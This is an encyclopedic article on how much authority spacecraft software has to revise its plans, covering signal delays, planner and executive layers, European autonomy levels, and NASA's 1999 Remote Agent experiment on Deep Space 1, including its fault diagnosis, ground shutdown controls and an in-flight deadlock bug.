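# Onboard replanning authority in autonomous spacecraft

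## Why spacecraft need authority to change their plans

A robotic spacecraft follows a plan that people on Earth make, often days or weeks ahead. In onboard replanning, software on the spacecraft revises this plan in flight, for example because a drive took longer or the batteries hold less energy than expected, or because a camera photographed an erupting volcano. Replanning authority is the set of plan changes that a spacecraft may make and carry out without asking "the ground", which is engineers' term for the people and computers on Earth that command a spacecraft and read its data. Most missions have granted very little of this authority. Remote Agent, which ran on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, was an early exception with unusually broad authority. NASA has since flown planners on an Earth satellite and a Mars rover.

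### How the ground runs a mission

Operators on the ground normally control a spacecraft through a command sequence, a list of commands stored in its memory that run at fixed times or when simple conditions are met. According to Chapter 15 of NASA's primer *Basics of Space Flight*, subsystem engineers and instrument scientists submit the commands they want and the times to run them. A sequencing team merges these into one time-ordered file, which the project team debates, tests, checks and simulates before uplink (transmission to the spacecraft).

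Part of the checking concerns flight rules, the constraints that operators place on every command or plan. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, gives an example from Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that imaged the Earth's surface from low orbit. Its operators were not allowed to leave the Hyperion instrument on for more than 19 minutes because of heat limits. Software now does much of this checking. The Perseverance team edits the Mars rover's activity plans in a web tool that continuously rechecks the constraints, according to NASA's *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*.

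The spacecraft's computer releases most commands when an onboard clock reaches a set count. One load of commands may last for weeks or months of quiet cruise, while a long and complex load for the closest part of a flyby may run out within hours. The spacecraft sends back telemetry, which consists of thousands of measurements such as voltages, temperatures and switch positions. A controller compares the telemetry with a list of expected events and, if something is wrong, follows a response plan that the project has already approved.

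Operators can also send commands for immediate execution, but NASA regards this as the riskier method. Someone may pick the wrong file from a set with similar names, or make a typing error in a hurry. The slow preparation and review of a sequence therefore help guard against mistakes. Nobody reviews a plan that onboard software makes an hour before it runs, so ground teams have to review the software, its model of the spacecraft and its permitted choices instead.

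Rovers need new instructions more often than a probe in cruise. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes Mars surface operations as having a strategic plan, a long-term plan for the next three to five sols (Martian days), and a tactical plan that specifies every activity for the next cycle, often a single sol. When Spirit and Opportunity began work in 2004, building one sol's commands took 17 hours, according to *The Cyborg Astrobiologist*; by July of that year the team had cut this to four or five. Each rover received nearly all its commands for the day before it woke.

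### Light time and contact gaps

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so nothing can shorten the delay between a spacecraft and Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal from Mars took 13 minutes and 48 seconds to arrive. An operator who reacted instantly to a fault would have been responding to an event almost 14 minutes old, and the reply would have taken just as long to reach Mars. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, written by Mars Express operators, describes this difficulty.

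| Destination | One-way light time | Shortest possible exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Dimorphos, a small near-Earth asteroid, at impact in 2022 | 45 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| Mars | about 4 to 24 minutes | about 8 to 48 minutes |
| Bennu, a near-Earth asteroid, October 2020 | 18.5 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Jupiter, July 2016 | 48 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Saturn, 2004 to 2017 | 67 to 85 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes |

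A landing on Mars is shorter than almost any of the exchanges possible there. Perseverance took about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the surface in February 2021, while its signal needed more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time the team heard that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground, as NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* points out. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions.)

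Small asteroids pose the same problem even when they are close. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test flew into Dimorphos at 21,600 kilometres an hour, so it covered some 540 kilometres in the 1.5 minutes of one exchange with Earth. Johns Hopkins APL developed the mission's navigation software and gave it control for the last four hours. The OSIRIS-REx probe had to collect its sample from Bennu without live guidance. Aerospace America put the operation at 4.5 hours, and contact with the surface lasted about six seconds, according to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx TAGs Surface of Asteroid Bennu*.

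Entering orbit takes longer, but still not long enough for controllers on Earth to intervene. The command that started Juno's arrival sequence at Jupiter travelled 860 million kilometres, which took 48 minutes according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick Into Planned Autopilot*. Cassini had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to be captured by Saturn in 2004. The signal delay never fell below 67 minutes during the mission's orbital tour, by NASA's figures, and it was 84 minutes that day. Controllers could therefore confirm the start of the burn only 12 minutes before it was due to end, and any reply would have reached Cassini 72 minutes after the end.

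Docking is different because it is slow. A vehicle closing at ten centimetres a second, a plausible speed for the final approach, takes 100 seconds to cover the last ten metres. Near the Moon, controllers could follow such an approach and call it off with a few seconds' lag, as long as the radio link held. They could not do this for a docking in Mars orbit, even when Mars is closest to Earth.

A Mars rover has fewer exchanges with Earth than the signal delay alone would allow, because it sleeps to save power, communicates largely through passing orbiters, and waits for people who need hours to build and check its commands. Even at the longest Mars delay, several exchanges would otherwise fit into a 24.6-hour sol. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) gives an example sol for Perseverance with an uplink, science before the drive, the drive itself, images afterwards, radio passes,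 several stretches of sleep, and a block of spare time as margin. The margin lets a fixed plan absorb some delays, but it is wasted if the work goes quickly and is too short if the work goes very slowly. The available energy also varies, and activities sometimes fail outright. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) gives these uncertainties as reasons for putting a scheduler on the rover.

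Spacecraft near Earth also have gaps in contact. A satellite in low Earth orbit has a negligible light delay, but Tran and colleagues report that it typically has eight chances a day to communicate. With passes of roughly ten minutes each, it is out of contact for more than 22 hours a day. They add that some deep-space missions make contact once a week or once in several weeks. Missions share the antennas, so teams negotiate tracking time months or years before launch, and few missions get continuous coverage.

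### Planner, executive and flight software

Engineers usually divide the onboard work among three layers that operate at different speeds. Earth Observing-1 had all three.

The planner is software that chooses and schedules activities to meet goals within constraints. A goal is a result that the ground requests without specifying the commands to achieve it, such as an image of a certain volcano on the next pass. CASPER, the planner on Earth Observing-1, worked on a timescale of tens of minutes and handled events whose effects could last several orbits. A planner can respond to a problem by plan repair, which changes part of an existing plan to remove a conflict, or by replanning, which produces a new plan or revises the rest of the current one. It usually must not change activities that fall within the commit window, a protected period just before they start.

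The executive, the layer below the planner, turns planned activities into commands, checks their effects and handles small failures. On Earth Observing-1, it reacted within several seconds. It compared the satellite's condition with what each command required before sending it, then checked for signs that the command had arrived and taken effect.

The flight software operates the hardware directly and runs whether or not a planner is on board. It is the fastest of the three. On Earth Observing-1, it sent the executive engineering data four times a second. It also contains fault protection, a set of monitors and prepared responses that usually do not depend on the planner. The strongest common response is safe mode, a minimal state in which power, temperature and communication are secured and the spacecraft waits for instructions from the ground.

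All three layers rely on the state estimate, which software infers from sensors and models and which covers the spacecraft's position, attitude, speed and the condition of its equipment. On Earth Observing-1, each layer checked the requests of the layer above. Such checks catch bad plans but are less effective against a bad state estimate, because several layers may be using the same wrong value.

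The ground team's job also changes. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) proposes a workflow in which the uplink team conveys what scientists and engineers intend and then has to predict what the onboard software will do with it. That prediction is comparatively easy with a fixed sequence.

### A ladder of authority

"Autonomous" can describe a spacecraft that retries one failed command or one that picks its own targets, so it helps to divide the authority into levels, ordered roughly by how far the outcome can depart from what ground controllers approved.

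1. Run a fixed sequence. The spacecraft releases each command at its time and alters nothing.
2. Wait or retry. The executive on Earth Observing-1 could hold a command back until the satellite had reached the state the command needed. It could not hold it for ever, since other commands in the sequence depended on it.
3. Shift times. The activities stay the same but start earlier or later. An activity that ends off schedule by more than a set amount is one of the events that prompt Perseverance's planner to build a new schedule, according to NASA JPL (2025).
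4. Drop an activity. CASPER could delete low-priority requests when the satellite was about to overuse a resource.
5. Reorder. A rover might photograph an outcrop before a drive instead of after it. Order matters here, because the drive may take the outcrop out of view.
6. Choose another method. The result stays the same and the commands differ, for instance because a second camera replaces one that has failed. Fault protection has long done this in a narrow form. Many spacecraft carry a timer that restarts with every command from Earth; if it runs out, after a week perhaps, the software assumes a broken receiver and can switch to the spare, as NASA's *Chapter 11* of the same primer explains.
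7. Add a goal. Opportunity's software detected rocks during long drives and selected some for further pictures. Engineers later developed this into the procedure that points Curiosity's ChemCam instrument, according to *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024).
8. Abandon the plan. The spacecraft enters safe mode, or it aborts: it breaks off a manoeuvre and moves to a prepared safer state.

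The order of these powers does not reflect how dangerous they are. Dropping a routine image does little harm, but dropping the only observation of a flyby could defeat the mission's purpose. Spacecraft also don't acquire the powers in this order. Abandoning the plan is among the oldest, and spacecraft that may not reorder two photographs can still stop everything and call for help. Sometimes the ground deliberately takes that power away. Cassini's programme manager, Robert Mitchell, explained in NASA JPL's *Cassini Spacecraft at Saturn's Doorstep* that engineers had programmed the spacecraft to continue its burn at Saturn even in an emergency. If it had stopped to wait for advice, it would have flown past the planet.

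European missions have a coarser official scale. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for ESA, national agencies and industry, and its *Space segment operability* (2025) defines four levels of autonomy for normal operations. At E1 the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, with a limited onboard capability for safety. At E2 the spacecraft can also store and execute a sequence planned on the ground. At E3 it adapts by starting prepared procedures when certain events occur. At E4 it replans on board to meet its goals.

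Waiting for a condition would fall somewhere around E3. Most of the ladder above it falls under E4, which covers both a scheduler that may only move activities the ground has chosen and one that may add its own. Abandoning the plan is outside the scale because ECSS treats fault management separately. An operator can therefore learn little from the level alone about what a spacecraft may do.

The conditions that the standard attaches to every level of autonomy are more useful in practice. The ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually. In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground restores it, and the ground controls recovery from safe mode. The standard also requires that a deep-space craft typically be able to continue normal operations without contact for ten days, plus the longest period in which the Sun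 interferes with the radio link. During that time, the ground cannot switch off any of the craft's autonomous functions.

### The price of waiting and the price of acting

The harm from waiting for instructions from Earth depends on the situation. Sometimes there is none. OSIRIS-REx found Bennu's surface far rockier than expected, and the team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky for the touchdown. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the spacecraft switched to an experimental method based on camera images. It could stay near the asteroid while people on Earth worked this out. A rover that stops after a failed activity is usually safe too, though it may lose the rest of its day. But an eruption or a flood may be over before ground controllers have planned a new observation, and waiting during a descent or a capture burn can lead to the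 loss of the spacecraft.

Ono and colleagues expect a greater share of decisions to move onboard. They propose highly adaptable craft for worlds that no mission has visited, which they argue would have too many possible configurations for the ground to manage over a slow, low-bandwidth and intermittent link. Their argument concerns missions that do not yet exist. The surprises they list from past missions support the need to adapt, but in the Bennu episode people were able to adapt from a distance because the spacecraft could wait.

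Acting on board also carries risks. Tran and colleagues point out that a spacecraft has thousands of components, many of them one of a kind and hard to characterise, and that the software must decide on limited information. The computers they describe were also far weaker than ordinary personal computers of the time. A typical mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the next launch opportunity may be years away. If the state estimate is wrong, a planner can satisfy every constraint in its model and still do damage. Operators see the error in telemetry only after a delay. At Saturn, a wrong action would have run for more than two hours before a correction could arrive, and for days if no antenna had been listening.

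## How Remote Agent planned, executed and diagnosed

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including the Remote Agent software and an ion engine, which can thrust gently for days. For parts of one week in May 1999, Remote Agent controlled the engine, the camera, some power switches and the spacecraft's attitude (the direction it points), working from goals instead of a command sequence. The spacecraft was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when the test began, according to a JPL press release, so a signal took more than 13 minutes to make the round trip.

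Remote Agent had four parts. The Mission Manager stored the goals, the planner turned them into a plan, the executive carried out the plan, and Livingstone diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. All four ran on top of the ordinary flight software. Monitors reduced the sensor readings to coarse values such as "high", "low" or "nominal" before passing them up.

### Models in place of prepared responses

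Programmers of conventional flight software decide in advance what the spacecraft should do in each situation and write instructions for it. Remote Agent's developers, at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL, instead wrote general search programs, called engines, that work out what to do using models of how a particular spacecraft is built and behaves. Another mission could keep the engines and replace the models.

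Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) explain in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* why they wanted the search to happen on board. A long mission in a harsh environment can produce too many combinations of failures for anyone to list a response to each. Designers usually cope by simplifying, for instance by assuming that only one thing fails at a time or by ignoring how one subsystem affects another. The resulting software is brittle or inefficient, which is one reason missions need so many people on the ground.

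Remote Agent relied on search, which many AI researchers of the time would have considered too slow for a control loop. Theorists had shown that even simple-looking planning and deduction tasks are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In response, Muscettola and colleagues cited experiments from the early 1990s on logical satisfiability, a standard test problem. Most cases were easy, and the hard ones lay in a narrow band between the solvable and the unsolvable. They inferred that most practical problems would be manageable if engineers designed the engine carefully. Remote Agent's performance on Deep Space 1 supports this inference better for diagnosis than for planning. Livingstone kept up with the commands as the executive sent them, but a single plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, using about a quarter of a 20-megahertz processor.

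### From goals to a plan

The Mission Manager held a mission profile, a long-range list of goals that could in principle cover a whole mission. According to Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, the profile flown on Deep Space 1 contained only two goals: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The Mission Manager selected the goals for the next planning period and passed them to the planner, along with the executive's projection of the spacecraft's state at the start of that period.

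The planner laid the plan out on parallel timelines, one for each thing it had to track, such as the spacecraft's attitude, the camera or the engine. Each timeline consisted of activities and conditions that lasted for some interval. "Turning towards the asteroid" is an activity and "pointing steadily at the asteroid" is a condition, but the planner treated them alike because both take time and can use resources.

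The model contained rules about which intervals must accompany which others. For a period of thrusting there were three:

- The engine must be in standby immediately before and immediately after.
- The spacecraft must point steadily in the thrust direction for the whole period.
- The thrusting uses 2,416 watts.

Such rules make a plan grow. Suppose that the planner places a period of thrusting on the engine timeline. The second rule obliges it to add steady pointing to the attitude timeline. Steady pointing has a rule of its own, that a turn must come before it and another after it, so the planner adds the turns. It doesn't compute how long a turn will take but requests the figure from the attitude control software. It also consulted the navigation software, which supplied the asteroids to photograph and the thrust profile. (The probe worked out its position by photographing asteroids against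 the stars.)

Some choices led to a dead end, such as when two activities together needed more power than the solar panels could deliver. The planner then undid its most recent choice and tried another, a method called chronological backtracking. Its developers also wrote rules of thumb for which option to try first. The planner could reject a low-priority goal that did not fit. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out and 90 to 134 constraints linking its parts.

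Remote Agent's planner built its plans from a model that included flight rules such as "take no pictures while thrusting" and "do not turn during a communication window with Earth". Such rules are normally used to check finished commands. In Remote Agent, a missing or wrong rule would affect every plan, and a checker using the same model would not detect the error.

Planning was so slow that the plan also reserved time for making the next one. The planner could work on the second period while the executive carried out the first.

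### Plans with flexible times

A command sequence sets an exact time for an action, such as 14:15 for the camera's first picture. Remote Agent's plans gave ranges of times within which activities could start and end. Such a plan is a temporal network, which is a set of events, such as the end of a turn, joined by constraints of the form *a* ≤ *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ *b*. The second event must come at least *a* and at most *b* minutes after the first.

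In an example with invented numbers, the spacecraft first turns towards an asteroid, which takes 10 to 30 minutes. It then takes pictures for 20 to 40 minutes, and the executive can stop at any point in that range. Finally, it turns to the thrust direction, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. Each activity begins when the previous one ends, and the last turn must be over by minute 70.

Adding up the shortest durations gives the earliest times, and working back from the deadline gives the latest. The pictures must be finished by minute 55 to leave room for a slow final turn.

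| Event | Possible times at the outset (minutes) | Possible times if the first turn ends at minute 28 |
|---|---|---|
| First turn ends | 10 to 30 | 28 |
| Pictures end | 30 to 55 | 48 to 55 |
| Second turn ends | 40 to 70 | 58 to 70 |

If the first turn takes 28 minutes, the executive enters that duration in the network and recalculates the remaining times. The camera then has between 20 and 27 minutes instead of up to 40. The activities stay in the same order and can still meet the deadline, so the planner does not need to replan. A fixed sequence that started the camera at minute 15 would have taken its first pictures while the spacecraft was still turning. To avoid this, it would have had to reserve the full 30 minutes every time.

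The plan is flexible only within its limits, so if the spacecraft is still turning at minute 30, it has broken a constraint and the plan no longer holds. The ranges therefore have to be realistic, and the team got at least one wrong at first. Bernard and colleagues report that planner tests assumed turns of no more than 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour.

### How the executive carried out a plan

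The planner specified abstract activities, such as taking a set of navigation pictures with the camera. The executive broke this activity down into commands for single exposures and checked throughout that the camera stayed on. It broke down each activity only as it came due, so it could take account of the spacecraft's condition at that moment.

Many activities had more than one method, as in the procedure Bernard and colleagues describe for reaching a given thrust level. If the engine was in standby, the executive switched on the engine's power, set the thrust level, and waited for confirmation before changing how the spacecraft controlled its attitude. If the engine was already thrusting, the executive only changed the level. If the engine was in neither state, the procedure reported a failure.

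The executive also had to keep conditions true after establishing them. When an activity needed a switch to be on, the executive placed a "property lock" on that switch. If the switch later appeared to be off, the executive interrupted every activity that depended on the lock and tried to turn the switch on again. An ordinary sequence would have sent the command once and moved on.

On Deep Space 1, the motors that swivelled the engine and those that turned the solar panels communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. Switching the board off and on could fix a communication fault in the engine's motors, but it also cut off control of the panels for a while. Any recovery therefore had to avoid disrupting anything else the plan relied on.

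### How Livingstone diagnosed faults

Livingstone diagnosed faults. Its model described each component by a handful of modes. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". For each mode, the model included a rough description of what the sensors should show. Livingstone tracked the executive's commands, predicted the resulting readings, and compared them with the monitors' reports. A combination of modes counted as a possible diagnosis only if it was consistent with all the readings.

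Each power relay in the model consisted of a switch and a sensor that reported the switch's position. For example, suppose the executive commands a switch off, but the sensor still reads "on". Assume, with invented figures, that a switch sticks on once in 1,000 cases and a sensor sticks at "on" once in 100, independently of each other.

| Switch | Sensor | Reading that the model predicts | Fits the reading "on"? | Likelihood beforehand |
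|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Working | Off | No | About 99 in 100 |
| Off | Stuck at "on" | On | Yes | About 1 in 100 |
| Stuck on | Working | On | Yes | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Stuck on | Stuck at "on" | On | Yes | 1 in 100,000 |

The reading rules out the normal case. Of the three that remain, a faulty sensor is the most likely, so Livingstone would report that the switch had in fact turned off. If a separate current sensor then shows that electricity is still flowing, a faulty position sensor can explain the readings only if the current sensor is wrong as well. If that too happens once in 100 cases, the double failure has a likelihood of 1 in 10,000. The stuck switch is now ten times more likely than the double failure and becomes the diagnosis.

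The real model had 57 components. Its twelve switches alone allowed almost 14 billion combinations of modes, far too many to check one by one. Livingstone checked the most likely combinations first and used each contradiction to narrow the search. In the example, the reading "on" rules out the pair "switch off, sensor working", so the search can skip every larger combination that contains this pair.

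The method also works when no sensor observes the faulty part directly. One of the simulated faults was a thruster valve stuck closed. From an error in the spacecraft's attitude, Livingstone could infer that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. Recovery did not require identifying the valve, because switching to a different attitude control mode dealt with either case.

For recovery, Livingstone ran the same search on the same model, this time to find the optimal set of commands for restoring what the executive needed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, specifies that Livingstone recommended a single action at a time. If the repair needed several steps, the executive carried out the first, and Livingstone used the new readings to recommend the next.

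Bernard and colleagues call the search sound and complete with respect to the models, but a complete search of an incomplete model can still miss the true state. The developers therefore included an "unknown" mode, which fits any behaviour. With it, Livingstone could detect that a component had failed in an unforeseen way, but could not identify how. Livingstone had less protection against bad input. During the second run in May 1999, a lost monitor message made its state estimate diverge from the engine's real state. After the flight, the developers extended Livingstone to follow several likely states at once and to reinterpret past commands when new readings ruled those states out.

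### The order of escalation

When an activity failed, Remote Agent tried the responses that disturbed the plan least before it gave the plan up.

1. Alternate method. The executive tried another way of achieving the same result, if its procedures contained one, or simply sent the command again.
2. Recovery request. The executive asked Livingstone for an action that would restore the condition it needed. It could go to this step directly.
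3. Clean abort of the plan. If no recovery remained, or a firm deadline had passed, the executive ended the failed activity and discarded the rest of the plan, since later activities might depend on conditions that no longer held.
4. Standby. The executive put the spacecraft into a safe, idle configuration.
5. New plan. The executive reported the current state, including any equipment it now considered broken, and requested a plan for the remaining goals. When this was ready, it left standby and resumed work.

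The first two steps took place within the existing plan and required no replanning, provided that the activity's time range had enough slack for the retries. A flexible plan could therefore accommodate small faults as well as slow turns. The last three steps caused a much longer delay, because the spacecraft idled while the planner worked, typically for an hour or so. Bernard and colleagues therefore judged the planner unsuitable when a response was needed within seconds or a few minutes. They thought the executive and Livingstone were better suited to critical phases such as entering orbit.

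Unlike safe mode, standby counted as a normal condition in the flight software, so the software's own fault protection did not activate and nobody on Earth had to restore the spacecraft. Remote Agent was meant to continue with whatever equipment still worked. According to JPL, it would stop and wait for help from Earth only if the problem was too serious for a new plan.

The fifth step was replanning, not plan repair: Remote Agent kept the goals and built everything else again.

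### The stuck camera

The team could not count on a real fault occurring during the experiment, so it simulated several by feeding Remote Agent false monitor readings. One of the simulated faults led to a new plan.

The team first wrote a six-day scenario in which the plan called for taking asteroid pictures and then switching the camera off. A simulated fault held the camera's power switch on. When the executive commanded the switch off, the monitors still reported it as on. Livingstone diagnosed that the switch had not moved and recommended a recovery, which also failed. After repeated attempts, Livingstone classified the switch as permanently stuck.

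The old plan could not continue because it required the camera to be off. The executive ended the activity with a failure, discarded the plan and put the spacecraft into standby. It then reported to the planner that the camera was on and would stay on. The planner returned a plan that kept the other goals with the camera on. Because the planner counted the camera's power consumption whenever it was on, it had to fit the ion engine's 2,416 watts and everything else into the remaining power.

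In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project, worried about thermal effects, told the team not to switch the camera off. Nayak and colleagues describe how the team compressed the scenario into two days and left the simulated fault active throughout, so that the software could never turn the camera off. Remote Agent did not send the switch commands to the hardware. In flight, it encountered the simulated failure and produced the new plan on the first day or soon after, before it started the engine.

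The episode showed that a spacecraft's own computer could carry out the whole process from diagnosing a fault to producing a new plan. It is weaker evidence that the system could handle unexpected faults, because the engineers had chosen the fault and rehearsed the case on the ground, and Livingstone's model already included "stuck on" as a mode.

### What the software decided and what the ground kept

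Within a narrow area, Remote Agent could replan without approval. It could move or reorder activities, drop a goal, choose another method or discard the whole plan. People on the ground had set the terms for each of these choices.

| Matter | Remote Agent's choice | The ground's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Which low-priority goals to reject if they did not fit | The goals themselves, and changes to them during the run |
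| Engine | When to start and stop within the plan | No more than about 12 hours of thrust |
| Power | Which activities to run at the same time | The forecast of what the solar panels would supply |
| Flight rules | How to satisfy them | Which rules the model contained |
| Faults | The likeliest cause and the remedy | The model of each component, and word that a device was working again |
| Control | When to discard a plan and request another | When Remote Agent started and stopped |

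Operators could also narrow the planner's freedom by inserting a specific activity into the mission profile. The planner treated the activity as a goal, checked it against the model and added whatever was needed to support it. For the flight, the team allowed the spacecraft to point only its main antenna towards Earth or its camera towards an asteroid, with the solar panels facing the Sun in both cases. Operators who wanted less autonomy could send a complete plan, or an ordinary sequence, for the executive to run.

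Even people within the project disagreed about how far the ground could predict the behaviour of such software. Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent did not differ in kind from conventional fault protection or attitude control. Those systems also issue commands based on the spacecraft's current state, and engineers trust them because tests have shown the limits of their behaviour. But they acknowledge that no method yet existed for characterising Remote Agent's behaviour in novel situations, and that the team found it hard to say exactly where correct behaviour was guaranteed. Different parts of the model could rest on conflicting, unwritten assumptions. When the team found such a problem late in the preparations, it sometimes left the model unchanged and added a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of that situation.

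## How controllers kept hold of Remote Agent, and what happened in flight

Nobody could guarantee how Remote Agent would behave in every situation, so the Deep Space 1 project made sure it could switch the software off. Remote Agent ran on the spacecraft twice in May 1999, once for 29 hours and once for about six. Three unplanned problems arose, and one stopped the agent from carrying out its plan while the ion engine was running.

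### The gate between the agent and the spacecraft

Remote Agent had no direct access to the spacecraft. Every message between the two passed through the Remote Agent Experiment Manager, which was part of the ordinary flight software and had been on board since launch. The manager handled three commands: START unpacked the agent's compressed code into memory and ran it, STOP ended a run normally, and ABORT killed the agent if the manager detected something abnormal. When the agent was not running, the manager discarded all messages addressed to it, so the rest of the flight software worked the same way whether or not the agent was running.

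Nayak and colleagues explain that the manager ended a run by cutting off communication between the agent and the flight software before stopping the agent's process. A malfunctioning agent therefore lost control of the hardware at once, even if its process took a while to end. They say this tight control was one of the important reasons the project accepted that controllers could easily take back the spacecraft.

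A single command disabled the agent, and either the ground or the onboard fault protection could issue it. The ground could not always do so in time, because a command took nearly seven minutes to arrive and the spacecraft could not communicate with Earth while its camera pointed at an asteroid. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team kept the agent and fault protection from interfering with each other by having Remote Agent react at slightly lower thresholds, which gave it the first chance to fix a problem. If the fault persisted, fault protection would terminate the agent and deal with the fault itself. Livingstone, the diagnosis module, could also request an abort. Its model included some switches that the agent never commanded, so that Livingstone could recognise when the power system was in a state outside the experiment's scope.

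The project also limited the agent to 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory, 16 megabytes of file space and 45% of the processor. It ran at a very low priority, just below the program that released ordinary command sequences.

With the shutdown command in place, the team saw only two ways the agent could endanger the spacecraft. It could use too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or it could send improper commands. The team tested the first case on the ground with a script that used up those resources. To guard against the second, subsystem engineers reviewed the commands from rehearsals of the expected scenario, and software checked them against the flight rules. This safeguard was weaker because the planner could produce a plan in flight that nobody had rehearsed.

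The planner made the spacecraft team more uneasy than any of the agent's other modules. The Remote Agent team therefore ran an identical planner on the ground with telemetry from the spacecraft to predict what the onboard one would do. They also compiled a file of predicted events so that the right specialists would be on duty when, for example, the engine was due to start.

### How the experiment shrank

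NASA originally selected Remote Agent as part of Deep Space 1's main flight software. In March 1997 the project switched to software adapted from Mars Pathfinder, and Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days. Its team planned two runs. The first would last 12 hours and was meant to build confidence. The executive would carry out a plan made on the ground, and the ion engine would stay off. The second run would last six days and use onboard planning.

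In March 1999, the project ruled out switching the camera off. It also limited thrusting to about 12 hours, instead of four days, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team built both limits into the compressed two-day scenario.

These limits reduced the harm the agent could do, but they made planning harder. The longer scenario had gaps between activities, which let the planner fit everything in without undoing earlier choices. In the compressed version, the planner had to backtrack and sometimes ran out of time. The team arranged the new scenario to avoid the worst combinations. Their analysis showed that the planner would still fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible starting times, so they prepared a procedure for that case.

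| Scenario | Source of the plan | Ion thrust | Simulated faults | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Ground | None | A failed sensor | Dropped in May 1999 |
| 6 days | Onboard planner | About 4 days | Stuck camera switch, communication failure, stuck thruster valve | Replaced in March 1999 |
| 2 days | Onboard planner | About 12 hours | As in the 6-day scenario, with the camera fault active throughout | Halted after 29 hours |
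| 6 hours | Onboard planner | Planned but not carried out | Failed electronics unit, failed sensor, stuck thruster | Run on 21 May 1999 |

The 12-hour run was dropped for lack of time. Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, recorded in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999) that the spacecraft detected a problem on the evening of 6 May, while the ground was sending it the Remote Agent files, and its protective software put it into safe mode. A transmission from Earth had broken off just beforehand, and engineers were investigating whether that was the cause. Controllers restored normal cruise by the next afternoon, but the spacecraft had deleted a software change that Remote Agent needed. Sending and installing it again took until 11 May.

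The experiment had been scheduled within a three-week period starting on 10 May. The recovery took the first week, and the project reclaimed the third to prepare for the asteroid encounter. That left only the week of 17 May, so the project agreed to go straight to the two-day scenario.

Bernard and colleagues consider the decision to skip the first run strong evidence that the project had come to trust the software, but the shortage of time explains it at least as well. Skipping the run also removed a low-risk chance to see the executive fail in flight, since the ion engine would have been off during those 12 hours.

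### 17 May: an unfamiliar search

Controllers handed over the spacecraft on Monday 17 May, and at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time a telemetry packet confirmed that the scenario had begun. Rayman expected it to last 48 hours.

The first surprise was that the planner backtracked much more while working on its first plan in flight than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under conditions that the team believed were practically identical. The backtracking showed up on a display that plotted the depth of the planner's search against the number of options it had examined. The plot is a straight diagonal if the planner never undoes a choice, but in flight the line bent away from the diagonal.

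The onboard planner still produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to the file listing the asteroids to photograph, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on the ground testbed, so the onboard planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

Bernard and colleagues present the episode as proof that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. They argue that although this combination of pictures was new, tests had covered how the planner handled each one. They also acknowledge that their own discomfort mirrored the objections of people who distrusted autonomy. The planner did cope, but the episode exposed a weakness in how controllers predicted its behavior. An identical planner on Earth reliably predicts what the onboard one will do only if all their input files match, and nobody had noticed that one file did not.

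Over the following hours Remote Agent dealt with the simulated stuck camera switch and made its second plan. It then turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, took the pictures and started the ion engine.

### 18 May: the engine that stayed on

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop as expected. The spacecraft was healthy, and most of the agent still seemed to be working, but the executive was no longer carrying out the plan.

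The cause was an error in how two of the executive's tasks took turns. The executive ran many tasks at once, and the processor switched between them at moments the programmers did not control. Each of these two tasks regularly slept until the other sent it a signal. A counter tracked the signals so that a task would not miss one that arrived while it was busy. Before sleeping, the task compared the counter with the value it had last recorded, and slept only if the two were equal.

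Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct the failure from the code. With the two tasks labelled A and B, it went like this:

1. Task A checked the counter, found no new signal from B, and was about to go to sleep.
2. Before A was asleep, the processor switched to B.
3. B sent its signal. The counter rose, but no task was yet asleep waiting for the signal, so it woke nothing.
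4. B went to sleep until A sent a signal in return.
5. A resumed where it had left off and went to sleep without checking the counter again.

Each task was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which is called a deadlock. The underlying flaw was a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two events happens first. If B's signal had come slightly earlier, A would have detected the change in the counter, and if it had come slightly later, A would have been asleep and the signal would have woken it. The remedy is to enclose both the check and the start of the wait in a "critical section", a stretch of code that the processor must finish before it switches to another task.

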